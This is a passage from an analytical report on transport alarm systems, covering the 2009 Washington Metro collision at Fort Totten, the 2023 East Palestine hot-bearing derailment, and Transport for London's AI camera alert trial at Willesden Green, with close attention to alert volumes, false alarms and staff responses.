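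The designers intended any fault to leave the system in a safe state. If the transmitter fails, the signal stops, so the block shows as occupied and the trains behind it stop unnecessarily. A train receives speed commands only in blocks that show as occupied. Without a command, its speed limit falls to zero and it stops.

The circuit near Fort Totten, called B2-304, was 738 feet long and failed by showing the track as clear when a train was on it. On 17 June, five days before the collision, a crew replaced the part that feeds the transmitter's signal into the rails. To get the circuit working again, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, the transmitter's electronics produced stray pulses that travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energized even when a train was in the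 block. In later tests, the circuit detected trains when the power was set to either 30% or 60%.

Almost every train that crossed B2-304 over the next five days briefly disappeared from the system. Each one lost its speed command, coasted into the next block and reappeared there. But train 214's driver had slowed to about 25 mph in heavy traffic, although the limit was 45, and the train stopped inside the block. The system treated the track as empty, and at 4:57:20 it began commanding train 112, the next train behind, to travel at 55 mph.

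### Eight thousand alarms a week

The control-centre software raised two kinds of alarm about track circuits. Each week it raised about 5,000 "failed-occupied" alarms, which meant that a block showed as occupied although no train seemed to be near it. It also raised about 3,000 "failed-vacant" alarms, which meant that a block showed as vacant although the software calculated that a train should be there.

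The two kinds of alarm together averaged one every 76 seconds. The control centre had three consoles, each normally staffed by two controllers. Each console displayed only the alarms for its own part of the network. If the alarms were divided evenly among the consoles, each pair of controllers received one about every four minutes. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms of both kinds.

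A block that wrongly shows as occupied delays trains, but one that wrongly shows as vacant can hide a train from the one behind it. Many failed-vacant alarms, however, involved no train. In a common fault that staff called bobbing, an empty block flickers between vacant and occupied. If two neighbouring blocks bob at the same moment, the software registers a train. When both turn vacant again and no block ahead becomes occupied, the software treats the train as lost and raises a failed-vacant alarm for each block. The precision of the 3,000 weekly alarms is unknown because it is unclear how many concerned a real train.

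Because bobbing was so common, the transit authority, WMATA, classed both kinds of alarm as "minor". A message appeared on the two controllers' shared screen, and if nobody acknowledged it within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. A "major" alarm stayed until someone dealt with it. An icon on the track diagram, red for failed-occupied and white for failed-vacant, could outlast the message, but it too disappeared once the circuit seemed to be working. The NTSB found it unclear what controllers had to do about these alarms, and noted that managers had designated them as needing no specific response.

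The software also had a filter for "ghost trains", the false trains that bobbing created on the screen. It removed more than 1,000 of them a week. If every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the filter deleted the train from the display without raising an alarm.

### What the system recorded about the failed circuit

Track circuit B2-304 had been unreliable for 18 months before the collision. It began bobbing in December 2007, a few hours after a crew replaced one of its parts. The maintenance desk opened a work order in February 2008 and closed it that September with no record of what anyone had done. The bobbing continued, though the circuit was still detecting real trains then.

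After the work on 17 June 2009, the circuit was bobbing again, and the recorded data show that it missed the first train of the day. The crew watched two trains go through and thought the circuit had detected both. Their leader reported the bobbing, and the maintenance desk opened a new work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody acted on it before the collision. A second crew noticed the bobbing during a routine inspection, but the circuit passed their test and the bobbing stopped, so they did not report it to the maintenance desk.

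According to the NTSB, the control-centre software would have raised an alarm each time track circuit B2-304 gave a false indication. Over five days, those alarms would have been among about 5,700 others. Investigators also reconstructed what the controllers' screen showed in the last minute before the collision.

| Time | On the track | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 4:57:02 | Train 214 was entering B2-304 | Train 214 on B2-304 and on B2-312, the block behind it |
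| 4:57:19 | Train 214 had stopped inside B2-304 | Train 214 on B2-312 only, with a failed-vacant icon; B2-304 normal and empty |
| 4:57:38 | Train 112 was approaching | Train 214's label gone; B2-312 normal and occupied |
| 4:57:39 | Train 112 was still approaching | Train 214 gone; train 112 shown two blocks ahead of its real position |
| 4:57:46 | Train 112 was about 1,340 feet from the point of collision | Train 112 alone, with no fault icon on its blocks |
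| 4:58:10 | The trains had collided | Train 112 on B2-312, power off ahead, no faulty circuits |

The filter meant to remove ghost trains had removed a real train. The failed-vacant icon also appeared on the wrong block, B2-312, which was empty at 4:57:19, while B2-304, which was failing to detect the train, looked normal. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that every failure of B2-304 would have raised an alarm. An icon may have appeared briefly between the reconstructed images, or some of the alarms over the five days may have named a neighbouring circuit.

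### Whether alarm fatigue caused the collision

The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. This is plausible, but the NTSB inferred it from the number of alarms and did not measure how controllers' responses had changed. Measuring this would have been difficult because the alarms required no response and cleared themselves.

A controller with no experience of false alarms would probably have done no better in the final minute. The collision cut track power 48 seconds after the 55 mph command. In that time, the controller would have had to notice an icon on the wrong block, realise that a train had vanished and reach the driver of train 112 by radio. Controllers could not change the speed commands themselves. The NTSB concluded that they could not have been expected to know about the coming collision or to warn either driver.

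A controller who had investigated the failed-vacant alarms in the five days before the collision might have noticed that trains kept disappearing at the same place. But the maintenance desk already had a work order for B2-304, and another report might only have been added to it. WMATA gave priority to faults that stopped trains from moving. The supervisor of the crew that had worked on B2-304 told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains". Between 17 and 22 June, WMATA technicians completed nine other repair orders. Most of the work they finished in that period, counting routine maintenance, concerned problems that had kept controllers from setting routes. The order for B2-304 also lacked the incident ticket that would have put it on the list that maintenance managers reviewed.

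In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the faulty electronics and WMATA's failure to adopt a better circuit test as standard practice. It did not list alarm fatigue as a cause or contributing factor, although the contributing factors included WMATA's failure to maintain and monitor the train control system. It also found that the low priority managers gave such faults had probably influenced the technicians, controllers and drivers.

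Excessive alarms contributed to how WMATA treated the warning, but mainly because managers had decided in advance that the alarms could be left alone. The software accordingly deleted the messages after 60 seconds. This was closer to reasoned disregard than to fatigue or overload. The reasoning was sound for most failed-occupied alarms, which concerned errors on the safe side, but not for failed-vacant alarms, because an undetected train produced the same icon and self-deleting message as a bobbing circuit. Ranking the alarms by the harm they might signal would have separated the two kinds, though it would not have distinguished trains that were really lost from false alarms.

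Drivers faced a similar problem. A speed limit of zero usually meant a train was ahead, but on B2-304 it meant the system had stopped detecting the driver's own train. The driver of train 214 assumed the usual reason because he knew another train was at the platform ahead. Investigators found no record of any driver reporting the lost commands in the previous five days. More attentive drivers would not necessarily have done better, because the instrument showed the same reading in both cases.

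Overtrust is also a weak explanation. The NTSB thought the driver of train 112 had probably learned to trust the automatic system, which was driving her train, as the rules required. But a curve and a fence hid the stopped train until it was too late to stop, and she applied the emergency brake.

### The test that technicians did not know about

WMATA had seen a circuit fail in this way before. On 7 June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, then failed to detect the next train that stopped there. Both times, the driver of the train behind saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 feet short in one case and 20 feet short in the other. WMATA's engineers did not discover the stray pulses, but they learned that a circuit could detect trains at its ends and miss one in the middle.

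Technicians test a track circuit by laying a conductor across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The standard instructions required a test at only one position, ten feet inside the transmitter end. Twelve days after the Rosslyn incidents, WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a second test in the middle of the circuit. Four years later, NTSB interviewed five technicians and one supervisor who had all been working at WMATA in 2005, and none of them knew about the bulletin.

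Track circuit B2-304 passed the one-position test in June 2009. After the collision, investigators placed a conductor in the middle of the block, and the circuit failed to detect it. The leader of the crew that had replaced the part said she had tested three positions, but the NTSB doubted that the middle was one of them. It concluded that the proper test on 17 June or the next day would have exposed the fault in time to prevent the accident.

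After the Rosslyn incidents, the engineers had also written software to search recorded data for trains that the track circuits had stopped detecting. It looked for blocks that turned vacant less than three seconds after the next block turned occupied. A four-car train is about 300 feet long, so it would have to travel at 68 mph to clear a block in three seconds. If the block turned vacant sooner, the circuit had probably stopped detecting the train.

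The engineers recommended running this search once a month on three hours of peak traffic. A monthly check would have had less than a one-in-five chance of falling within the five and a half days when B2-304 was losing trains, but it would have had far more time to find other failures. A circuit just south of Fort Totten repeatedly lost trains between December 2007 and August 2009, despite several repairs. The Rosslyn circuit had lost trains intermittently since at least 1988, the first year with surviving data. Some managers said their staff ran the search monthly or weekly, but WMATA could find no records of the results.

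The search was better suited than the live alarms to finding lost trains because it tested for something a working circuit should never do. The live alarms only marked a mismatch, which bobbing could also produce. Watching those alarms more closely would have meant investigating thousands of mismatches a week to find the few that mattered.

### New alerts for lost trains

Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to analyse its track data in real time and raise an alert whenever a circuit stopped detecting a train. The alert was to lead to an immediate stop or a speed restriction. The NTSB also asked the Federal Transit Administration to press other transit operators to add similar protection if a single fault could stop their systems from detecting a train.

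WMATA replied that no company sold such a product. It began reviewing the results of its own search software twice a day, and in November 2009 it started developing an automatic version that found lost trains within minutes and emailed an engineer on call. An email minutes later would be too late if a circuit failed just as a train stopped on it, but it would have been soon enough for circuit B2-304, which had been failing for five days, if the engineer had taken it seriously.

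The new system therefore also needed a low false alarm rate. WMATA planned for it to ignore ghost trains and check each pattern against the length of the train, the length of the block and how fast a train can accelerate or brake. WMATA also considered letting an alert cut off speed commands automatically, so that safety would not depend on how quickly a person reacted, but that would have required extensive design and testing. In July 2010 the NTSB considered WMATA's response acceptable but not yet complete.

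NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA that August, made 15 further recommendations. They included removing all the older track-circuit electronics, testing regularly for stray pulses and making sure technicians understood safety bulletins. None directly addressed how the control centre classified or displayed its existing alarms. NTSB expected that better detection software would reduce the number of doubtful alarms.

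### The control centre in 2020

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the Metro's safety regulator, interviewed 21 of the control centre's 26 controllers for its *Safety Audit of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2020). The audit found that staff had come to tolerate or doubt some warnings, but it did not examine track-circuit alarms, so it cannot show whether there were fewer of them or whether staff handled them better.

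Controllers named stretches of track near 16 stations, and one bridge, where trains regularly lost their speed commands. The stations included Fort Totten, Takoma (the stop before it on the line in 2009) and Rosslyn. The problem had lasted years in some places, and controllers no longer saw any point in reporting it. The audit does not report that trains went undetected there, and speed commands can drop out for other reasons. But a lost command was the only sign of the B2-304 fault that drivers could see in 2009, and in 2020 a similar fault could again have been mistaken for a routine one.

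Controllers' overload had probably become worse. WMATA stopped running trains automatically after the collision and had not resumed by the time of the audit. Manual driving gave controllers more to do, but their procedures still assumed automatic operation. In July 2020 the control centre had 30 certified controllers, one more than five years earlier, and WMATA estimated it would need more than 50 once a planned fourth console opened. Several controllers had worked more than 20 days in a row.

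Under WMATA's written procedure for smoke and fire, staff at the desk that dealt with stations were to start by assuming that a report was a false alarm. On 6 June 2020, a station manager at Capitol Heights reported a smell of smoke, and the desk staff repeatedly asked whether it might be brake dust. Four minutes passed before they asked whether the station needed the fire department, and some trains kept running in the area. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission ordered WMATA to rewrite the procedure.

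## Hot-bearing detectors and the 2023 East Palestine derailment

Norfolk Southern, one of the largest US freight railways, gave a low rank to an early sign of an overheating wheel bearing, much as the Washington Metro treated a train's disappearance from its detection system as only a "minor" alarm. On the evening of 3 February 2023, a bearing on a Norfolk Southern train failed in East Palestine, Ohio, and 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars containing hazardous materials. A fire broke out, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. Nobody died as a direct result.

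Trackside detectors had measured that bearing's temperature 11 times in the previous six hours. The detectors applied fixed rules to the readings and did not use machine learning. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, investigated the accident separately from the NTSB and published its findings in July 2024.

### How a detector measures a bearing

A roller bearing at each end of a railway axle lets the axle turn freely. If the parts inside start to rub, friction heats them and degrades the lubricant, which makes the friction worse. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle overheats and breaks, and the car loses its support.

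A hot-bearing detector points infrared sensors at the bearings on both sides of a passing train and estimates their temperature from the heat they give off. The system then subtracts the air temperature, so railways state readings in degrees "above ambient". A sound bearing is usually 20 to 25°F above ambient. (A difference of 180°F is the same as 100°C.)

The sensors measure only the temperature of a bearing's outer surface. Heat from the rubbing parts takes time to spread outwards, so the surface of a quickly failing bearing can be much cooler than the inside. In Salem, about 19 miles before East Palestine, a detector read 103°F above ambient while a nearby security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the same bearing. FRA, Norfolk Southern and the manufacturer later tested the detector and found that it measured surface temperature as intended, but those tests could not show that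 surface temperature reliably indicates the temperature inside.

A large temperature difference between a bearing and its mate, the bearing at the other end of the same axle, suggests a fault, because both have travelled at the same speed through the same weather. So does a sharp rise from one detector to the next, even if the latest reading isn't especially high.

### Who received which alert

Norfolk Southern had two ranks of alert. An "absolute" alert went to the train crew as an automatic radio announcement and to a remote monitoring desk as an electronic message. A "non-critical" alert went only to the desk, and the crew would not know about it unless someone contacted them. FRA gives these criteria:

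| Alert | Criterion | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | More than 200°F above ambient | Crew and desk |
| Non-critical: warm bearing | More than 170°F and up to 200°F above ambient | Desk |
| Non-critical: differential | 115°F hotter than the mate | Desk |
| Non-critical: trend or spike | Rising readings at several detectors, or a jump between two | Desk |

The NTSB's account differs on how the railway handled readings between 170 and 200°F, but the Salem reading was far below that range.

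The first nine of the 11 detectors recorded bearing temperatures between 21 and 44°F above ambient. Some of those readings were high for a sound bearing, but there was no steady climb from the first (44°F) to the ninth (38°F), so even a good trend rule would have had little to detect before Salem.

| Time | Place | Reading above ambient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
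| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical alert to the desk; camera filmed fire and sparks |
| 8:46 p.m. | New Waterford | No detector | Camera filmed the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 253°F | Absolute alert to the crew and the desk |
| 8:54 p.m. | East Palestine | – | Train derailed |

Norfolk Southern did not own the cameras and could not see their footage at the time.

The Salem reading produced an alert only because it was 65°F higher than the reading at Sebring. If the bearing at the other end of the axle was at a normal temperature, the two differed by about 80°F, less than the 115°F needed for a differential alert. The software therefore classed the reading as a "bearing temperature spike", its code for a single elevated reading.

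The analyst at the desk did not notice this alert, but noticing it would probably have changed little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), the railway's rules called for no action after a single elevated reading. In FRA's slightly different account, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. But the procedure set no time limit, did not specify what the operations centre should do with the email and had no way of passing the alert to someone else if the analyst failed to respond.

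According to both accounts, the rules did not require the crew to stop. An inspection was compulsory only after a different alert, for a bearing trending hot across several detectors. After Salem, the bearing had only one clearly elevated reading, and the next detector was in East Palestine. A crew that knew about the spike might have stopped anyway, and FRA thought an inspection could have found the failing bearing.

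The alarm in East Palestine came too late. The bearing passed the detector at 8:52:45, and the radio announcement reached the crew 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing the nearly two-mile-long train for a red signal. The derailment set off the emergency brakes 64 seconds after the announcement.

The Salem detector sent a correct alert to the desk but no alarm to the crew, the only people who could stop the train and inspect the bearing. The same event would therefore count as a hit in a study of desk alerts but a miss in a study of crew alarms.

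### One analyst for the whole network

A single analyst, working from home in a 12-hour shift, monitored alerts from every Norfolk Southern detector. The analyst handled an average of about 300 alerts per shift, or about one every two and a half minutes, according to NTSB interviews cited in local television station WFMJ's *NTSB hearing day 2 update* (2023). A single alert could occupy the analyst for longer than that if a crew had to stop and inspect a train.

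At 8:13 p.m., the analyst was handling absolute alerts on three other trains. He told investigators that he "didn't see it when it first came in" (WFMJ, *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*) and that more staff would help catch such alerts. A company manager testified that the analyst learned of the bearing's problems only after the derailment.

The analyst also had no formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom. The Los Angeles Times reports that he would often run to get his lunch and hurry back to his screen. While he was away, nobody was watching for non-critical alerts anywhere on the network. By June 2024 Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty at a time and was trying to add a third.

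FRA concluded that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident. The procedures probably mattered more. A second analyst might have seen the Salem alert within a minute or two, but would have had no instruction to stop the train. A rule requiring an inspection after a temperature spike could have worked even with one analyst, if the system also sent the alert to the crew.

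### A low rank, not alarm fatigue

None of this shows that the analyst had alarm fatigue. He was working on three alerts that the system ranked higher, as an operator should, rather than dismissing this one because earlier alerts had been false. His workload is better evidence of overload than of alarm fatigue. Investigators did not report how quickly he had answered alerts earlier in the shift or in his career, so there is no way to tell whether his responses had slowed.

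The crew had no chance to show alarm fatigue, because they received only one alarm about this bearing, about a minute before the derailment, when they were already braking.

Concern about fatigue may still have influenced how railways rank their alerts. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026) explains that railways typically announce a reading to the crew only if it exceeds a set threshold, to spare them "notification fatigue". This is a sensible aim, but at Norfolk Southern the weaker warnings went to one person who already had hundreds of alerts to handle.

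### The cost of a lower threshold

To catch the bearing in Salem, Norfolk Southern would have had to lower its 200°F threshold for alerting the crew by about half. A lower threshold catches more failing bearings but also stops more sound trains, because each train has many sound bearings that could set off a false alarm.

A freight car usually has four axles and therefore eight bearings. The 149 cars in this train would have had about 1,190 bearings, and the train passed 39 detectors between its origin and the derailment, so the detectors would have taken roughly 46,500 readings. If one reading in 10,000 set off a false alarm, the crew would have had to stop needlessly four or five times. Even at one in a million, about one such journey in 21 would include a needless stop.

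Weather makes it harder to choose a threshold. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade association, notes that bearings in good condition can reach high surface temperatures on hot, sunny days. A threshold that is safe in an Ohio winter could cause many unnecessary stops in a southern summer. Such stops increase transit times and operating costs, according to Minnesota's study.

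It is unclear how many extra stops a lower threshold would cause. Neither FRA's investigation nor AAR's account of the changes since the derailment reports what share of hot-bearing alarms are correct or how many trains stop for sound bearings. FRA also does not report whether the crews of the three other trains found anything wrong that evening. The NTSB considered more research necessary before railways lower their thresholds further. That research would need to record what inspectors find when they examine suspect bearings, including those with readings below the present thresholds, so that it counts misses as well as false alarms.

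A railway also has options between ignoring a doubtful reading and taking the car out of service. Under AAR's recommended practices for "key trains", which carry specified amounts of hazardous material, a train may continue after a detector reports a bearing defect if the crew's inspection finds nothing, but at no more than 30 mph until it passes the next detector. If the same car sets off that detector too, the crew must remove the car from the train.

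That approach uses the second detector to check the first, so one false alarm delays the train without the customer losing a car. But the approach depends on the inspection. The train already averaged about 30 mph between Salem and East Palestine, so a speed limit alone would probably not have saved this bearing.

### New thresholds and closer detectors

The largest freight railways have since adopted common, lower alert thresholds, according to the magazine *Trains*. Since 1 July 2025, AAR has also required railways to remove a car from service when a bearing reaches 170°F, down from 200°F, according to its *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026). Someone must first confirm that the bearing is hotter than others on the train, which should exclude many bearings warmed only by the sun. The rule also covers a bearing that is 95°F hotter than its mate.

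Neither limit would have caught the bearing in Salem. Its reading was 67°F below the new threshold, and it was probably only about 80°F hotter than its mate. The new threshold is still useful for bearings that heat up more slowly or show more of their heat on the surface.

Closer detectors might have caught the overheating bearing sooner. After the accident, the large railways agreed to reduce the average distance between detectors to about 15 miles, with exceptions for routes that have more advanced monitoring. The industry planned about 1,000 new detectors. Each hot-bearing site costs $200,000 to $350,000, according to Minnesota's study.

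The detectors on the train's route were already fairly close together. Mileposts in FRA's report show gaps of roughly 11 to 22 miles, so an average spacing of 15 miles would have been only a modest improvement. But an extra detector in New Waterford, almost exactly 15 miles beyond Salem, would probably have given the crew an alarm about six minutes earlier than the one in East Palestine did. The bearing was glowing when it passed a camera in New Waterford at 8:46 p.m.

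### Looking for trends

Trend analysis is more relevant to this accident than the lower threshold because it uses the change in a bearing's temperature. Each large railway used to have its own method for finding bearings that were heating up. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* reports that all six Class I railroads, the largest freight companies, now apply a common algorithm alongside their own and have agreed to share the alerts it produces. AAR calls the common algorithm a "trending rule" and does not describe it as machine learning.

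Sharing alerts should help when a car passes from one company's tracks to another's, because the new operator would otherwise not know that a bearing had been warming up. AAR doesn't report how many failing bearings the algorithm has found, how many trains it has stopped unnecessarily, or any other results. Nor does it explain how quickly a crew must act on an alert. Norfolk Southern's software had already flagged the temperature jump in Salem as unusual in 2023, so a better algorithm would help only if its alerts led to an inspection.

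Railways can also use the K value, an industry measure of how far a bearing's temperature departs from those of a wider group of bearings. Because a hot day warms all the bearings, it should cause fewer false alarms with this measure than with a fixed temperature limit.

Another measure is to combine temperature readings with data from acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of a damaged bearing and may find a defect before the bearing overheats. The extra data could reduce missed defects without adding as many false alarms. But in 2024 FRA described acoustic detectors as a newer technology present at only a limited number of places in the United States.

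### Machine learning and inspection by camera

The clearest use of machine learning is in inspection portals, which take thousands of images of each car, from all sides, as the train passes at full speed. Software flags possible defects in the images, and an expert decides whether they are real.

Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, assessed this technology, and Minnesota's study summarises the results. The system found defects that manual inspection had missed, including a wheel defect serious enough for the railway to stop the train immediately. Snow and ice affected the images in a few cases. Experienced inspectors were more accurate than less experienced ones when compared with the portal's results. The wheel defect shows that the learned models can be useful, but the summary gives no detection or false alarm rates from which to judge how often they would be wrong in daily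 service.

Portals also cannot replace hot-bearing detectors. Their cameras may show a damaged wheel or grease leaking from a bearing, but parts rubbing inside a bearing may leave no visible sign until the bearing is close to failure.

### What the regulator has done

FRA does not regulate trackside detectors. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, federal rules did not require railways to use them, or specify where to put them or when to stop a train. FRA has instead made recommendations through safety advisories. In the first, in March 2023, it urged railways to review their alarm thresholds, consider real-time trend analysis and train the staff who work with detectors. It issued further advisories in June 2023 and July 2024.

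FRA (2024) also inspected detectors on 28 railways and assessed how the largest companies' dispatching centres dealt with alarms. Minnesota's study reports that inspectors checked more than 2,600 detectors and found maintenance problems at about 4.6% of them, such as poor alignment or sensors that had drifted out of calibration. That share is fairly low, and the detectors that measured the East Palestine bearing were not among the faulty ones. A Federal Register notice (2024) describes a more relevant problem, inconsistencies in how railways handled detector data.

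Progress towards binding rules has been slow. FRA's advisory committee, which had been working with railways and manufacturers on detectors, had paused its activity by March 2026, when Minnesota published its study. According to the study, the Railway Safety Act of 2025, a bill that would require federal regulations for detectors, had seen no action in the House of Representatives as of October 2025. The February text of a newer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on defect detection. Ohio has passed its own detector law, but federal law may override it.

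A useful measure of the new detectors' success would count bearing failures per million train miles and the stops crews made for bearings that turned out to be sound. The overall train accident rate, which AAR reports fell by 14% in 2025, can't measure that success. Minnesota's study attributes only about 10% of train accidents nationally to faults in locomotives and cars, so preventing them all would not have produced a 14% fall.

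## AI camera alerts at Willesden Green station in London

Transport for London (TfL) ran a proof of concept (PoC) at Willesden Green, an Underground station on the Jubilee line, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. The trial tested software for detecting about 30 kinds of event, ranging from a person on the track to a discarded coffee cup.

### Old cameras and learned models

According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the system used machine learning models to detect people and objects in the camera images. For some kinds of event, a fixed rule then triggered an alert, for example once someone had sat on a platform bench for more than 10 minutes or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds.

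TfL wanted to help a station with many passengers and few staff. It had also learned from Network Rail's trial of similar technology at Waterloo that a large station caused engineering problems and that new cameras were very expensive. At Willesden Green it therefore used the existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. There were 24 of them, according to a passage about a technical fault.

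Staff and specialists narrowed 77 possible uses to 11, including safeguarding, unattended items and fare evasion. Most of these had several "triggers", each for one kind of event. To train the models, TfL staff acted out the events, sometimes at night when the station was closed, and a police firearms officer walked around with a machete and a handgun.

The old cameras limited what the software could find. For most uses, the project team had to mark out a zone in the image, and the software was unlikely to detect anything outside it. Direct sunlight and strong shadows also interfered with detection.

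Early equipment faults stopped alerts. A graphics processor failed, and the team took a few days to notice that some expected alerts were missing. The system was also offline for several days because its SIM card had used up its data allowance. A supervisor who relied on the system could have mistaken the lack of alerts for a quiet station. TfL later added reports showing whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the software was processing.

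### What the 44,000 alerts were

The software generated more than 44,000 alerts. Station supervisors received just over 19,000 of them in real time, and TfL kept the other 25,000 for analysis. Most of those 25,000 concerned fare evasion, and TfL had agreed with the trade unions not to send such alerts to station staff because of concerns about violence.

| Type of alert | Number | Sent to supervisors |
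|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | No |
| Unauthorised access | just over 7,000 | Yes |
| Safeguarding | 4,639 | Yes |
| Crime and antisocial behaviour | 720 | Yes |
| Stranded passengers | 127 | Yes |
| Unattended items | 76 | Yes |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Yes |
| Litter, person on the floor, person on the track | not published | Yes |

These figures include alerts from staged tests, so they overstate the number of real events. They are also not fully consistent. Fare evasion alerts alone outnumber the 25,000 alerts that TfL kept for analysis, and the published counts for alerts sent to supervisors total only about 12,600. Litter and the other uncounted types may explain much of the shortfall.

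Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong* describes nearly half of the 44,000 alerts as "false or misdirected". TfL's documents do not support this. The mistake may come from the 19,000 alerts (43%) sent to supervisors, but TfL did not classify those as false. The other 25,000 were not misdirected either, because TfL never intended them for station staff.

### How often the software was wrong

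Supervisors could mark an alert as "Valid (Action Required)", as "Valid (No Action Required)" if it was a nuisance alert, or as "Invalid" if the software had made a mistake. TfL reports that staff acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received and recorded only 1% as invalid.

That 1% is not a reliable false discovery rate, because nobody judged the alerts that staff left unacknowledged and the staged tests would have added correct alerts. It is also hard to reconcile with the alerts for unfolded bikes and e-scooters, which TfL switched off after several months because so many were false. The model could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter.

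Bikes and scooters had generated 644 of the 720 alerts in the crime and antisocial behaviour group. Staff acknowledged 63% of that group, or about 454 alerts, so at least 378 of the acknowledged alerts must have been for bikes or scooters. But 1% of the alerts sent to supervisors is only about 190. Staff must have marked many false alerts as valid unless around half of the acknowledged bike and scooter alerts were correct. A supervisor who saw a harmless child's scooter might reasonably have chosen "no action required".

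TfL did not publish how many alerts fell into each of the two valid categories, so the share of nuisance alerts is unknown. It called the results for unattended items promising but gave no accuracy figure, so they can't be compared with SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects, of which only 8% were relevant.

TfL also did not publish a detection rate for any type of event. Its project team looked for missed events by staging incidents and watching recordings. For fare evasion, the team used the misses it found to improve the models, and the number of alerts then rose sharply. The earlier models had evidently missed a lot of fare evasion, but nobody reported how much the improved models still missed.

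Detection is hardest to assess for the rarest hazards, such as weapons. No real weapon was reported during the trial, so the six weapons alerts presumably all came from tests. A detection rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many tests were run.

TfL had also wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it settled for detecting raised arms. O'Malley notes in *Test tube* that some of these alerts came from people who had just put their arms in the air. There were 66 alerts and no reported violence against staff, so it is unclear whether the trigger would have detected a real attack.

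TfL suggested that threatened staff who could not reach their radios might raise their arms to call for help. Relying on this would have been risky because supervisors did not acknowledge 37% of alerts in the crime and antisocial behaviour group, although they may have seen some of those alerts.

### Accurate alerts that did not help

The first trigger that TfL launched detected litter, such as newspapers and paper cups that passengers had left behind. The model was very accurate, but the station already had a regular cleaning schedule and the many alerts frustrated staff, so TfL switched the trigger off.

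The system also sent alerts when people went through the gates at the ends of the platforms, which passengers are not supposed to pass. Staff found these alerts extremely useful overall. However, some trains ended their journeys at Willesden Green, and each time the software correctly detected the driver walking through one of the gates. TfL had not realised how often this happened. It removed that gate from the system, so neither drivers nor trespassers there would trigger alerts any longer.

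The fare evasion software looked for "tailgating", in which two people pass through a ticket gate together. It often flagged parents with children, especially when children were travelling to and from school. TfL marked these alerts as invalid, even though the software had correctly detected two people. TfL then excluded anyone shorter than the gate. This kept the other tailgating alerts, whereas the litter trigger had to be removed completely. Station staff never received the alerts about parents, so these did not distract them.

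Alerts for a person on the floor were more useful. Staff had prioritised this trigger, and it detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help. It also detected people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, and rough sleepers at the station entrances, whom staff could then watch remotely and assist. TfL does not report how many such alerts there were, or whether the software helped anyone get assistance sooner.

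Staff had also asked for alerts about passengers stuck at the ticket gates or on the stairs. They had described wheelchair users who arrived thinking the station had a lift, which it does not. Together, the triggers for stranded passengers and wheelchairs produced only 186 alerts in the year, about one every two days. Staff had not raised concerns about bikes or e-scooters.

### How supervisors used the alerts

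Supervisors could see the alerts on a computer or an iPad, with one or more still images of each event. The station office had only one computer screen, which staff also needed for other applications, such as train tracking. TfL therefore mounted a large iPad beside it that could show only the alerts. A pop-up appeared whenever a new alert arrived.

The system sent an average of 55 alerts a day, about as many as in the M25 radar trial, but staff at Willesden Green did not have to answer them because TfL had agreed with the unions that using the system would be voluntary. At some point, 25 supervisors and managers used it.

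Some supervisors valued the alerts and used the system on every shift. Others rarely worked at the station and forgot their login details or how the system worked. A small group did not want to use it. In the later months, staff acknowledged fewer alerts.

Alarm fatigue could have caused this decline, but so could changes in staff or fading interest in a temporary trial. Correct alerts can irritate people, as the litter alerts did, but TfL had switched those off. TfL would have needed to follow the same supervisors over time and compare their responses to useful and useless alerts to separate these explanations.

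Supervisors' responses also varied by type of alert. They acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, although TfL had based some of the time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts. Of the 4,639 safeguarding alerts, 1,953 were for people sitting on a bench, most of them probably just waiting for a train, and 2,194 were for people over the yellow line. More than 300 alerts led a supervisor to make an extra announcement asking passengers to stand back, a quick response to a possible danger even if most of the passengers were in no trouble.

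Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then set the software to acknowledge any alert automatically after one hour. This would have lowered the average without making anyone respond sooner. The Washington Metro's software similarly acknowledged minor alarms by itself after 60 seconds, so in both systems an alert could be marked as acknowledged without anyone having seen it.

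Staff feedback led TfL to remove some triggers. Night-shift supervisors also asked that, when the station was closed, TfL turn off every alert except the one for a person on the track. They already knew who was in the building, so an alert about someone walking through a gate gave them no new information. But a person on the track was in enough danger to justify an alert at any hour.

To improve the response rate, TfL suggested making the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment. Compulsory use would probably increase the number of acknowledgements, but staff can press a button without looking carefully at the picture. TfL also suggested connecting the system to applications that staff already used, which would at least save them some work, because they had to record any action separately in the station's own logs.

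### Detecting people on the track

TfL's later work has focused on people falling onto the track. It began on the Docklands Light Railway (DLR), where trains normally run automatically. After the death of Flora Shen, a coroner was concerned that help for someone who fell on the line seemed to depend on a passenger noticing. TfL's *Inquest into the death of Flora Shen* (2020), a joint letter with the line's operator, Keolis Amey Docklands, acknowledged that the railway had more than 1,000 cameras, too many for staff to watch at once.

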